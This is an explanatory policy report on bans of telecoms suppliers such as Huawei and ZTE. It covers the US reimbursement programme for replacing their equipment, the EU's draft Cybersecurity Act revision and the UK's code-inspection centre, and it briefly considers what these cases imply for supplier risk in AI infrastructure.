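# Vendor exclusions in telecoms and what they imply for the security of AI in critical sectors

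## What vendor exclusions are and how their effects are judged

A vendor exclusion is a rule that bars named suppliers, or suppliers from named countries, from a sector or a class of systems. The best-known cases concern Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of mobile network equipment. Several countries banned their products in the 2010s, fearing that the equipment could be used against its owners. Governments have since applied exclusions to software and AI, as in the US order against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Officials call a supplier they accept for sensitive systems a trusted vendor, and they usually judge it by its ownership, home jurisdiction and conduct as well as its product quality. The opposite, in European usage, is a high-risk supplier, whose home state might force it to disrupt a service or compromise a product.

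### The forms an exclusion can take

Exclusions differ mainly in what happens to equipment already in place. In the US, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council of agencies that recommends orders against suppliers, and the council's rule defines two kinds (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of future purchases by federal agencies, but agencies can keep using what they already own until it wears out. A removal order requires agencies to take the product out of their systems. An agency can ask for a waiver, but it must give a compelling reason and describe how it would limit the risk. Neither order binds private companies, except federal contractors that a particular order covers. The orders can cover products ranging from telecoms equipment to all types of cloud services, so a hosted AI model would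 fall within their scope.

A ban on sale or import reaches private buyers as well as government agencies, but on its own it does not affect equipment that customers have already installed. A ban on use can have much the same commercial effect as a ban on sale. The law firm CMS, in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, says the use ban in a draft EU law would in practice exclude the components concerned from the market.

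In subsidised replacement, public money helps pay for the removal. The main example is the US programme that reimburses small carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment and installing another vendor's.

Exclusions often combine these forms and set deadlines. The EU's draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2 and dated January 2026, would give mobile operators three years to remove high-risk suppliers from key parts of their 5G networks, according to Cullen International, a regulatory research firm. Fixed and satellite networks have no date yet. Fines for using banned components could reach 7% of annual turnover. The draft also includes milder measures, such as limits on data transfers, remote data processing and outsourcing, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*. The January text would also have let the EU designate whole countries as risks, but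 member states have reportedly abandoned that power (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Chinese equipment makers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

### Compromise and dependence

Two fears drive these rules. The first is that the supplier, or a state acting through it, will deliberately use the product to spy, sabotage or commit fraud. *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018) explains why electronics raise this fear more than other goods do. It argues that buyers of electronic equipment enter a long relationship with its maker because they can't see most of what the device can do, software updates let the maker change it long after the sale, and an internet connection lets the maker receive data from it or even operate it.

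Proven examples are rare. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria while the Syrian radar malfunctioned, and an alleged leak later suggested that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its chips. Lysne leaves open whether that is true. His well-documented case comes from papers that Edward Snowden gave to the press, which showed that the US National Security Agency had manipulated Cisco routers and servers to send internet traffic back to it.

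The other fear is dependence, because supply can stop even if nobody tampers with the equipment. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a list of companies that may not buy American products, and Huawei could no longer use US-made chips in its equipment (Friis and Lysne, 2021, *Huawei, 5G and Security*). A hospital or grid operator that relies on one foreign supplier could likewise lose access to spare parts, repairs and security fixes. This can happen even without hostility. The European Commission's *Member States publish a report on EU coordinated risk assessment* (2019) gives a supplier's commercial failure as an example of how a major dependency could interrupt supply.

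Excluding a vendor to reduce the risk of compromise can worsen dependence on the remaining vendors, because there are fewer of them. The most detailed European estimate is in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. GSMA Intelligence expects only one or two major suppliers to remain for some products, such as microwave connections, if the EU proposal becomes law.

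### Product risk and supplier risk

Product risk comes from flaws in the product, such as careless code, a weak default password or an exploitable bug. Testing can find such flaws, though never all of them. Supplier risk comes from a state's power over a company. Critics of Huawei point to China's 2017 Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese companies to hand over information to the country's intelligence services and to comply with them. Laboratory tests cannot measure how likely that is. EU documents treat the two risks separately. In a presentation, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2024), listed foreign state interference with a supplier as a separate scenario from network intrusion, and the CSA2 draft refers to "non-technical" risk.

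Friis and Lysne argue that if inspectors could fully screen the software in a 5G network, it would not matter who supplied it, and the case for a ban would probably collapse. They think such screening is unlikely to be possible. One obstacle is complexity, since modern devices are too complex for people to analyse fully, and even their developers cannot fully control how they behave. Experts disagree on how serious this obstacle is, and Lysne found them about evenly split on whether a buyer can verify equipment from an untrusted vendor. Better analysis tools could reduce the obstacle further. Updates are a harder problem. A base station that passes every test in March can receive new software in April that copies call records or shuts the station down. Tests of the March version cannot rule this out, and neither can the supplier's good record, because its government could order the change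 later.

The same feature makes supplier risk easy to abuse. A company cannot clear itself through testing, and a security case can conceal other motives. Friis and Lysne conclude that economic and geopolitical rivalry also drove the American campaign against Huawei, and that outsiders cannot know the exact mix of motives. Companies that commented on the US federal rule worried that ties to certain countries would automatically make them suspect. The Federal Acquisition Security Council responded with a clause under which foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order, though it still considers foreign control and the laws of a supplier's home country.

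Excluding one company removes only one of many sources of supplier risk. The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that American computers and phones contain foreign-made chips, that engineers from over a hundred countries design and program them, and that any one of thousands of people could insert a back door alone. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier, 2019) also lists open-source software packages as a risk.

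### What a supplier can reach in AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure means the models, hosted services, chips, data centres and networks that AI systems run on. Lysne wrote about electronics in general, but his three channels (hidden functions, updates and a live connection) also show how much power a supplier keeps over each part.

| Part | What it is | What the supplier can still reach |
|---|---|---|
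| Hosted service | A model on the supplier's servers, to which users send their data | Everything: it receives the data, can change the model, and can end access |
| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters (weights) users download and run on their own machines | Nothing directly; behaviour from training stays in the weights, and newer versions come only from the supplier |
| Derived model | A model that someone makes by further training another model, or by training on its outputs (distillation) | Nothing directly; it may inherit behaviour from the original |
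| Chips | The processors that do the model's arithmetic | Updates to firmware and drivers; supply of replacements |
| Data-centre equipment | Servers, storage, power and cooling, with their control software | Updates, spare parts, and remote maintenance where the operator permits it |
| Networks | Routers, cables and mobile networks that carry data to and from the model | Updates and remote maintenance; any traffic that users do not encrypt |

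The largest difference in the table is between a hosted service and an open-weight model. One developer may offer the same model both ways, and a rule that simply names the developer treats the two alike. A user of the hosted version is exposed to both compromise and a sudden cut-off. Someone who runs the downloaded weights has no live connection to the developer and receives no updates, so the developer cannot switch the model off and the only remaining problem is hidden functions. That problem is real, particularly if the user gives the model tools and internet access, because the model could then use them to carry out harmful behaviour hidden in its weights.

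### Critical sectors

Exclusions usually apply first in sectors where a failure would hurt people who did not choose the supplier. The CSA2 draft takes its scope from NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which lists 18 critical sectors. Eleven count as highly critical: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business-to-business IT services, public administration and space. The other seven are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. Defence is not listed because the directive leaves national security to the member states.

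Critical sectors depend on each other. ENISA listed disruption to digital payments and health care, and a slower recovery of the energy grid, among the possible effects of an attack on telecoms networks.

### Four questions for every case

The cost of removal includes new equipment, the labour of installing it, working equipment scrapped early and any higher prices afterwards. GSMA Intelligence leaves write-offs and disruption out of its main figure and estimates price rises separately, at around €8.5 billion of extra investment cost between 2027 and 2030. Strand Consult, a telecoms consultancy that favours exclusion, disputes the price effect in its *Fact-Check*, arguing that Europe buys only about 12% of the world's radio access equipment (the masts and antennas that connect phones to the network) and so does not set its price.

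Estimates of how long an exclusion takes depend largely on the starting date. GSMA Intelligence counts three years from the day CSA2 becomes law. Strand Consult counts about 13, from 2018, when European governments began to worry about high-risk suppliers, to roughly 2031. An operator that waits for a planned upgrade to switch supplier pays little extra but keeps using the old equipment for longer.

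Residual risk is the risk that remains after a vendor is excluded. It includes the risk from excluded equipment during the years it is still running, and the risks that come with its replacement: flaws in the new equipment, the influence of the new supplier's government, and the dependence of many operators on the same few companies.

Judging an exclusion also means judging the substitute on security, performance, price and availability, and it may be better in some respects and worse in others. Operators told GSMA Intelligence that they expect replacement radio equipment to use more energy. Strand Consult doubts this and points to Denmark, where two of three mobile networks once relied on high-risk suppliers. It reports that several independent studies now find Denmark's 5G to be the best-performing in Europe. The US federal rule also covers substitutes, since its definition of "supply chain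 risk information" includes details of market alternatives to a supplier.

### Why the answers are hard to check

Evidence of compromise is often secret. The US rule lets the council withhold its recommendations and the information behind them from the public, and the council declined to commit even to publishing a list of the suppliers under orders. Secrecy has sound reasons, such as protecting intelligence sources, but an outsider who sees no public proof against a supplier cannot tell whether none exists or officials are withholding it. The benefit of an exclusion is just as hard to observe, because it consists of attacks that did not happen.

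There is also no control group. Strand Consult observes that the United States, South Korea, Japan and India all excluded high-risk suppliers and have stronger 5G networks than Europe. This shows that exclusion is compatible with good networks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of exclusion, because these countries also differ from Europe in regulation, investment and much else.

Most estimates of what vendor exclusions cost come from parties with a stake in the answer. Estimates already conflicted in 2019, when one put the cost at €55 billion and another at about $3.5 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*). For CSA2, the Commission, which wrote the proposal, estimated that mobile operators would pay €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year for three years (European Commission, 2026, *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment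 Report*). GSMA Intelligence estimated €30 to €40 billion, using figures from seven operator groups that paid for the study and would also pay for the removal. The highest estimate comes from a KPMG study for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which put the cost of replacing Chinese suppliers across all 18 sectors at €367.8 billion between 2026 and 2030 (The Standard, *EU plan to phase out Chinese tech*).

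These numbers differ partly because they cover different things. The Commission's total of €10.2 to €12.9 billion covers only mobile networks. GSMA Intelligence's figure for mobile networks is €16 to €22 billion, so comparing mobile networks alone reduces the gap from a factor of three to about 1.7. The upper end of the GSMA range also looks high. It assumes that operators outside the survey would pay as much per connection as those inside it, although 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the rest. GSMA Intelligence discloses this and calls the result an upper bound.

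Strand Consult's numbers also need checking. It estimates that Germany could replace Huawei's 5G radio equipment at 46,000 sites for about €50,000 each, which comes to about €2.3 billion, but it gives a total of €2.5 billion. It sensibly recommends looking at what operators spent when they switched vendors. Those bills are better evidence than any forecast, but they usually cover both the removal and an upgrade that the operator would have bought anyway.

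## The United States: replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in small carriers

The United States has an unusually detailed public record of what it takes to remove a supplier, because the government reimburses carriers for the work and checks their invoices. Many rural carriers had bought from Huawei and ZTE because the equipment was cheap, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*. Congress worried that the equipment might threaten national security. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 became law in March 2020, with a fund to help carriers replace it (Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2021)).

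### How the programme works

The Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to publish the Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It also required the FCC to run the fund, officially called the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program but usually known as "rip and replace".

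Only providers with 10 million customers or fewer could apply to the fund, which pays only for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to the FCC's *Stealth Communications Services, LLC* (2026). Providers with two million customers or fewer get priority for funding. Most participants are rural phone and internet companies, but others include school districts, a university and Gogo, which supplies internet service to business aircraft.

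A carrier plans the work, buys the new equipment and submits its invoices. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that administers the fund, and the FCC's Wireline Competition Bureau check each claim against a catalogue of typical prices. They also consider whether carriers normally incur that cost when replacing equipment, how the price compares with alternatives, and how the new equipment's functions compare with the old equipment's. The last comparison gives them grounds to question a carrier that tries to buy an upgrade with public money, so these invoices should be a better guide than most to the cost of removal.

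The work does not end when the last Huawei radio comes down. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. By its deadline, the carrier removes, replaces and disposes of all the covered equipment. The fund does not pay for physical work done after that date.
2. Within 10 days, the carrier files a final certification stating whether it has permanently removed everything that was in its network when it applied. If it hasn't finished, it can say so and has 60 days to file an update.
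3. Within 120 days of the deadline, it submits its last claims. It can ask once for another 120 days.
4. Within 60 days after that, it files a final spending report that compares what it spent with what it had estimated.
5. It then asks to close out. Ernst & Young checks the proof of payment and, if it has not already done so, visits to confirm that the carrier has destroyed the old equipment and used the money as intended.

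Carriers must keep their invoices and receipts for at least ten years after the final payment, and the FCC can audit them during that time. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation after a warning must repay everything it received. The FCC can also bar it from other subsidies.

### Three years on 40% funding

Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020, before carriers had submitted their cost estimates. The FCC later approved estimates totaling $4.98 billion, so when it approved the applications in July 2022, it gave each priority carrier only 39.5% of its approved costs. Level 3 Communications, which was not in the priority group, got nothing.

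The deadlines made the shortage worse. A carrier had one year from approval to draw its first payment and one year from that payment to finish the whole job, although the fund covered only about two-fifths of the cost. Carriers could borrow the rest, do part of the work, or ask for more time. Viaero Wireless, a rural carrier with a deadline in November 2023, asked for more time and told the FCC that "we lack the financial resources to complete the project".

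The FCC (2023) extended the deadlines for Viaero and four other carriers in October 2023. According to Wireless Estimator's *Telecoms get rip and replace extension*, all five new deadlines fell in 2024, and the carriers had cited shortages of equipment, workers and money. In its first report to Congress, in January 2023, the FCC had warned that many carriers had begun some work but might not be able to finish, mainly because they lacked funds.

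Congress fixed the shortfall in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid from an auction of radio spectrum. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025. In April it raised funding for every active priority carrier to 100% of the carrier's original cost estimate. It made the first payments on 8 May 2025, which set a new deadline of 8 May 2026. Level 3 received the remaining money, which covered 29.79% of its estimate, and has until 27 May 2027 to finish.

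The shortage lasted nearly three years, and during that time many rural networks kept running equipment that the government had called an unacceptable risk. The shortage may also have raised the final bill. Carriers told the FCC that prices had gone up since they filed their estimates in 2022, but the size of the increase won't be known until the final spending reports are in.

By 29 May 2026 carriers had filed 57,743 claims, and the FCC had approved $1.49 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That is 30% of the $4.98 billion in approved cost estimates and less than the $1.9 billion Congress first appropriated. The low total doesn't show that $1.9 billion was enough, because claims come in months after the work, and a carrier that could not see how to pay for replacing its whole network had good reason not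 to start. The total cost is still unknown, and the $4.98 billion is only an estimate of it.

Carriers that finished early could miss out on reimbursement. In September 2026 the FCC agreed to cover the cost of paperwork done between a carrier's removal deadline and its last claim, including legal fees and internal labour. Mediacom, which had already closed out, asked to re-enter the programme to claim its own costs. The FCC refused because the rules don't allow re-entry, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026).

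### How much is finished

On 15 June 2026 the FCC told Congress that carriers had certified 53 of the 126 priority applications as complete, or 42%. It had received requests to close out 22 applications and had finished closing out 12.

Progress since the previous report is harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared the 53 with 13 finished projects in December 2025, which suggests a fourfold rise in six months. But *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, which the same trade outlet published in May, described the 13 as participants that had started to close out. If that is right, the comparable June number is 22, and the rise is much smaller.

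Counting applications is also a misleading way to measure how many carriers have finished, because one carrier can hold many applications. Viaero holds 22 of the 126. If it finished all of them, the completed share would rise from 42% to 60%, although only one more carrier would be done.

The count understates what carriers have achieved, because an application is complete only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, disposed of it and installed the new. By spring 2026, several carriers had removed all the old equipment but had not finished the other steps. Advantage Cellular needed three more pieces of replacement equipment. Southern Ohio Communication Services had replaced all its equipment, but its disposal company had not yet quoted a price for transporting the old units. Flat Wireless had destroyed all its Huawei equipment but could not finish the new network because the FCC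 had put its payments on hold. These carriers count as unfinished even though they no longer run any Huawei or ZTE equipment, which was the main purpose of the law.

### Extensions and refusals

The FCC can extend a carrier's deadline by up to six months at a time if the delay is not the carrier's fault. In March 2026 it refused requests from WorldCell Solutions and the Waxahachie school district in Texas because neither had explained specifically enough why it could not finish. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) described this as a sign of a tougher approach. The refusals were without prejudice, so both could apply again. WorldCell filed a fuller request in April and received an extension to 31 August.

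On 1 May, a week before the deadline, the FCC granted extensions to 27 recipients in its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The 27 held 65 of the 126 applications, and most got until 8 November. The FCC said it expected no further extensions, since carriers had had full funding for a year and had known about their obligations for almost four years.

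The FCC granted more extensions anyway. In June, four more carriers, including Bristol Bay in Alaska, got three to six months (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In September, the FCC gave a second extension to four of the carriers from the May order. The longest, for NfinityLink, runs until 8 March 2027 (FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026)). This gives NfinityLink more than four and a half years from approval, compared with the two years the original rules allowed.

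The table shows how different the reasons and the remaining risks are.

| Carrier | Main reasons for delay | Old equipment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viaero | Late antennas and power units; too few tower crews | Carrier promised removal by the end of 2026 | 8 November 2026 |
| Union Telephone | Permits for 115 sites on government and tribal land | Removal unfinished in May | 8 November 2026 |
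| Gogo | Late software for the new air-to-ground network | Old network stays on until a nationwide switch | 8 November 2026 |
| Point Broadband | Access to the premises of 1,500 customers | Carrier planned to remove its own Huawei routers by October | 8 November 2026 |
| Copper Valley | Late core network equipment; integration with partners | All removed and disposed of | 8 December 2026 |
| Velocity | Shortage of mobile masts on trailers | All removed and disposed of | 2 February 2027 |
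| NfinityLink | Late generators, unsuitable core equipment, a ransomware attack | Some removal had to wait for new power systems | 8 March 2027 |

Viaero's promised date, the end of 2026, is seven weeks after its deadline of 8 November. The FCC accepted the promise as evidence that Viaero was putting removal first. The FCC's next report to Congress, due around the middle of December 2026, should show how many carriers met the November deadline.

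### What slowed the work

The FCC's June report draws on 80 status reports from carriers. About 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment (up from 17% in the previous report), 15% a shortage of labour (up from 9%), 15% bad weather (up from 4%) and 11% delays with permits or access to sites.

The growth does not prove that conditions got worse. Carriers stop filing status reports once they certify that they are done, so the harder cases make up a larger share of each round of reports. The last reports also came in around 30 March, when many carriers were preparing to ask for more time and had an incentive to list their problems. The individual requests for more time are better evidence, because carriers had to support them with documents such as emails from suppliers.

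Those requests show how equipment problems can delay a network replacement. Viaero explained that a crew cannot start at a site until every item has arrived, so a few missing parts can hold up several sites. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that it did not work with the rest of the network. The right one was due at the end of May, and Pine needed another ten weeks after that to tune the system. Some other equipment that Pine ordered in February or April 2025 did not arrive until December. Plateau Telecommunications needed 3,000 devices for its customers' premises, but the manufacturer stopped making them, so Plateau had to find another supplier.

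Gogo had a harder technical problem. It cannot run the old and new networks side by side, so it has to test the new one in flight, obtain certification from the aviation regulator, install software for its customers and then switch the whole country at once. None of this could begin until its supplier delivered the final software, which was already many months late.

Permits can take longer than the law gives a carrier to finish the whole job. Union Telephone said that federal and tribal agencies typically take 15 months to approve work, and that some approvals had taken 30 or even 51. Many permits then allow work for three months of the year or less. At Pine Belt Cellular, a migratory bird's nest stopped work on a tower until at least October 2026. Transport also limits the work in Alaska, where TelAlaska's equipment travels on barges that run only from about May to September, and Copper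 Valley has to fly materials to some sites by helicopter.

Customers can also delay replacement. Hotwire Communications had to replace devices at properties with tens of thousands of homes, and there were always some residents who did not answer its emails, calls or knocks on the door. Point Broadband could not remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had replaced the Huawei devices on its customers' premises.

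Other government programmes contributed to labour shortages. New Wave, in central Illinois, could not hire tower crews because several federally funded broadband projects needed them at the same time. Country Wireless, in Wisconsin, needed crews that the tower owner had certified. When the crew it had booked withdrew, the replacement could not start until September.

### Competition from AI data centres

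The construction of AI data centres has also become an obstacle to removing Huawei equipment. Viaero blamed it for the shortage of power distribution units, which every mobile site needs. NfinityLink found a new supplier for its core network equipment after the first missed its delivery date, but the new one needed up to 12 months because data-centre construction had used up much of the supply.

A shortage of memory chips delayed two other carriers. WorldCell needed servers and network switches with current-generation processors and memory, and it described the shortage of these components as global and severe. The rest of its work had to wait for the servers. The delivery date for Advantage Cellular's last three pieces of equipment slipped from February 2026 to March, then April, and finally 18 May, ten days after the carrier's deadline, partly because of the memory shortage. The usual explanation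 for that shortage is again AI, since memory makers have moved production towards the chips that AI data centres buy in bulk.

A rural carrier ordering a few servers has little leverage against a technology company ordering tens of thousands. A government that orders a removal during a boom in server demand should expect longer waits and higher prices than its estimates assumed. The FCC's estimates date from 2022. The Act allows a six-month extension for all carriers if replacement equipment runs short, and carriers must report on availability so that the FCC can decide whether to grant one.

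### Checking that the equipment is gone

The FCC's completion figures are initially based on carriers' own certifications. Most carriers are inspected later, and enforcement cases from 2026 show why those inspections matter.

Stealth Communications, a fibre company in New York, had received $38.0 million from the fund when the FCC acted against the company. In November 2025 Ernst & Young made a scheduled visit to six sites that held or had previously held covered equipment. Stealth let the inspectors into four of them. According to Stealth's filings, the other two held 67 pieces of covered equipment and 81 pieces of replacement equipment. The FCC redacted Stealth's reasons for the refusal from the public version of its order and said it could not confirm them.

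In May 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty of $14,000, or $7,000 per site. The law allowed up to $188,491 for a single violation. The proposed penalty is about 0.04% of what Stealth had received, so it would hardly deter a carrier with something to hide. Having to repay everything is a much stronger threat, but it applies only if a carrier fails to correct a violation after notice. Three weeks before proposing the penalty, the FCC had extended Stealth's deadline to November because of permit problems.

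Two other companies could not account for equipment. Texas 10, a small carrier, certified in its final filing that it had removed, replaced and disposed of its covered equipment, but it had lost some of it and could not confirm its destruction. The company had not claimed money for the lost items, and it cooperated with the FCC. It paid $10,000 in July 2026 to settle the case (FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026)). Utah Broadband paid $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm that its equipment was properly destroyed, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

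A lost router is probably not much of a danger. Once it is unplugged, its maker cannot use it to reach the network it came from, although someone could resell it for use in another network. The reliability of the certifications is a bigger concern. Texas 10 wrongly answered yes to the question that the FCC uses to count finished projects, and as of June 2026 the FCC had completed its final checks on only 12 of 126 applications. In March, the FCC had reminded carriers to keep records of how they dispose of equipment, which is sensible but does not help with items that disappeared earlier.

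Texas 10 also removed its covered equipment without replacing it. It now has no operating income and expects to wind down by the end of 2026. The settlement does not attribute this to the removal, but the case shows that an application can reach final certification even if the carrier has not built a new network.

### The Covered List grows

The reimbursement fund deals with equipment already in place, while the Covered List mainly affects new equipment. The FCC refuses to approve new devices on the list, and companies need that approval to sell most communications equipment in the United States. In 2026 the government made the list much broader.

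In June the FCC extended the ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (Li, 2026, *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*). Earlier restrictions had concentrated on new models, so companies could keep selling devices that the FCC had approved years before. In July, Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026) described a proposal to ban the import and marketing of certain other devices with existing approvals, starting 30 days after a final decision. Neither step provides money for removing equipment, so a business that already owns such a device could be left with equipment that nobody may sell any more and no money to replace it.

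The FCC has also closed what it calls the component part loophole. Previously, a company on the list could not get its own device approved, but another manufacturer could build the listed company's components into an approved product. The FCC will now refuse any device with a "logic-bearing" hardware component from a firm whose own device it would have to refuse. Logic-bearing parts are roughly those that process data, unlike a casing or a screw. With some exceptions, online marketplaces must also show a device's FCC identification number at the point of sale.

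This partly answers Schneier's point that banning a brand leaves its chips in other companies' products. It also makes the rule harder to follow, because a manufacturer now has to know who made the processing parts inside the modules it buys. The rule does not affect components from Chinese firms that are not on the list.

The list now covers foreign-made routers as well as equipment from named companies, and internet providers needed an exemption to keep changing the hardware of the routers they use. The FCC granted one to AT&T and then a one-year waiver to members of the cable industry's association (Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year*). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reported the first waiver for robots. The FCC has asked for comments on splitting the list into one part based on who makes or provides the equipment and another based on its production.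 A ban based on where a product comes from is simpler to state than one based on a company's conduct, but it covers many more products that have no obvious replacement, which explains why waivers followed so quickly.

In October the FCC voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing American equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). In September, House Commerce Committee chairman Brett Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, introduced a bill that would give the committee's leaders more oversight of the FCC's Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

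### What the programme measures

The FCC judges the fund by how well it handles money. The agency aims to start reviewing a claim within 14 days and takes 1.73 days on average. It aims to request any missing information within 21 days and takes 4.79 on average. Fewer than one in a thousand payments have turned out to be improper. The FCC also counts how many applications carriers have certified as complete.

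None of these measures concerns security. The FCC does not report whether anyone found a hidden function in the removed equipment, or whether the new networks are better configured than the old ones. Destroying the old equipment makes it harder to check for hidden functions later, unless an agency examined samples beforehand. Carriers must report what they removed and what they bought instead, and the FCC publishes these reports without the confidential parts. An outside researcher could use them to see which suppliers gained, but not whether the new products have fewer flaws.

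Removing a device ends the supplier risk that came with it, so the number of devices removed is a fair measure of progress against that risk, though a poor one of how safe the network is overall. Attackers have other ways in. NfinityLink lost six weeks to ransomware in the middle of its replacement, and the hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into large American carriers without needing Huawei equipment.

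The count also leaves out equipment in networks whose owners never applied, and it covers only what was in a participant's network on the date of its application. It does not include new dependencies either. Copper Valley's new network relies on a core hosted by an alliance of rural carriers and a platform from the software company Mavenir, and the three organizations had to coordinate before the last part could go live. Sharing a core is probably cheaper for a carrier in remote Alaska than running its own. But a single fault or break-in at the shared core could affect several carriers at once, and the FCC's performance measures would not reflect this.

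## The United Kingdom: from inspecting Huawei to removing it

The United Kingdom spent a decade examining the kind of Huawei equipment that American carriers are now destroying. Operators could buy from Huawei while a security-cleared team read the company's code, and the government published much of what the team found. In July 2020 it still ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

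### How the inspection centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and officials and telecoms operators held other seats. Each year Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

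The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). That year they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole systems as operators had set them up. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average they did.

When HCSEC staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei until operators had protected themselves, as they did in 2019 (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020).

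### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler and other tools turn it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre's staff read source code in Banbury, but operators installed binaries that Huawei had built in China. Inspecting the source is of little use to an operator unless the binary matches it. The standard check, called testing for binary equivalence, is to rebuild the binary from the source and compare it with the official version.

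The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff had been sending only the source code for features that UK operators had bought. Huawei seems to have supplied the full code only from 2017. The build process then became the obstacle. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and many of its tools were long out of support. Some compilers were non-deterministic, so the same source could produce a different binary each time.

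By the 2018 report the centre had a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No UK operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that the operators weren't using. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but each was a special project, and the NCSC wanted Huawei's normal process to produce matching binaries.

In 2019 the four UK mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse different code for each operator. A match between the inspected code and the deployed software proves only that the inspectors read the right code. They must still judge whether it is safe, which is harder with AI models because their weights have no readable source code.

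### What the inspectors found

The inspectors found poor engineering. They compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software, the later of which should have included all of the company's improvements. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, from four releases. The later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

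The oversight board also thought some Huawei developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. On one circuit board that handled traffic from the public, about 11% of the calls to a basic memory-copying function used unsafe variants. In some places, programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that simply called the unsafe one.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other layers of protection. As far as the NCSC knows, nobody exploited the flaws in the UK. The NCSC also pointed out that most operators design their networks so that outsiders cannot easily reach this equipment.

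The board's verdict worsened as the centre learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 the board could give only "limited assurance", and it reached the same verdict in 2019 and 2020. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited the company with fixing specific faults. For example, operators and Huawei had dealt with about three-quarters of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, counting those that had reached the end of their supported life. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in software quality.

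In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC stated that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. They were basic engineering failures that any attacker might exploit. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, announced that the report had confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The board had not concluded that. It had given a view only on the origin of the defects that the centre had found, and at the time the centre could not be confident that the code it was reading matched the code in the installed equipment.

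The reports do not show that Huawei's products were worse than its competitors'. According to the NCSC, Huawei was the only supplier with which it had agreed such an arrangement. The same scrutiny might have found many faults in Ericsson's or Nokia's products.

### From a cap to a ban in six months

In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei but limit its role. It barred high-risk vendors from the core of 5G networks and capped them at 35% of the radio access network by 2023. Operators could use Huawei only under a plan that the NCSC designed, and that plan depended on the inspection centre.

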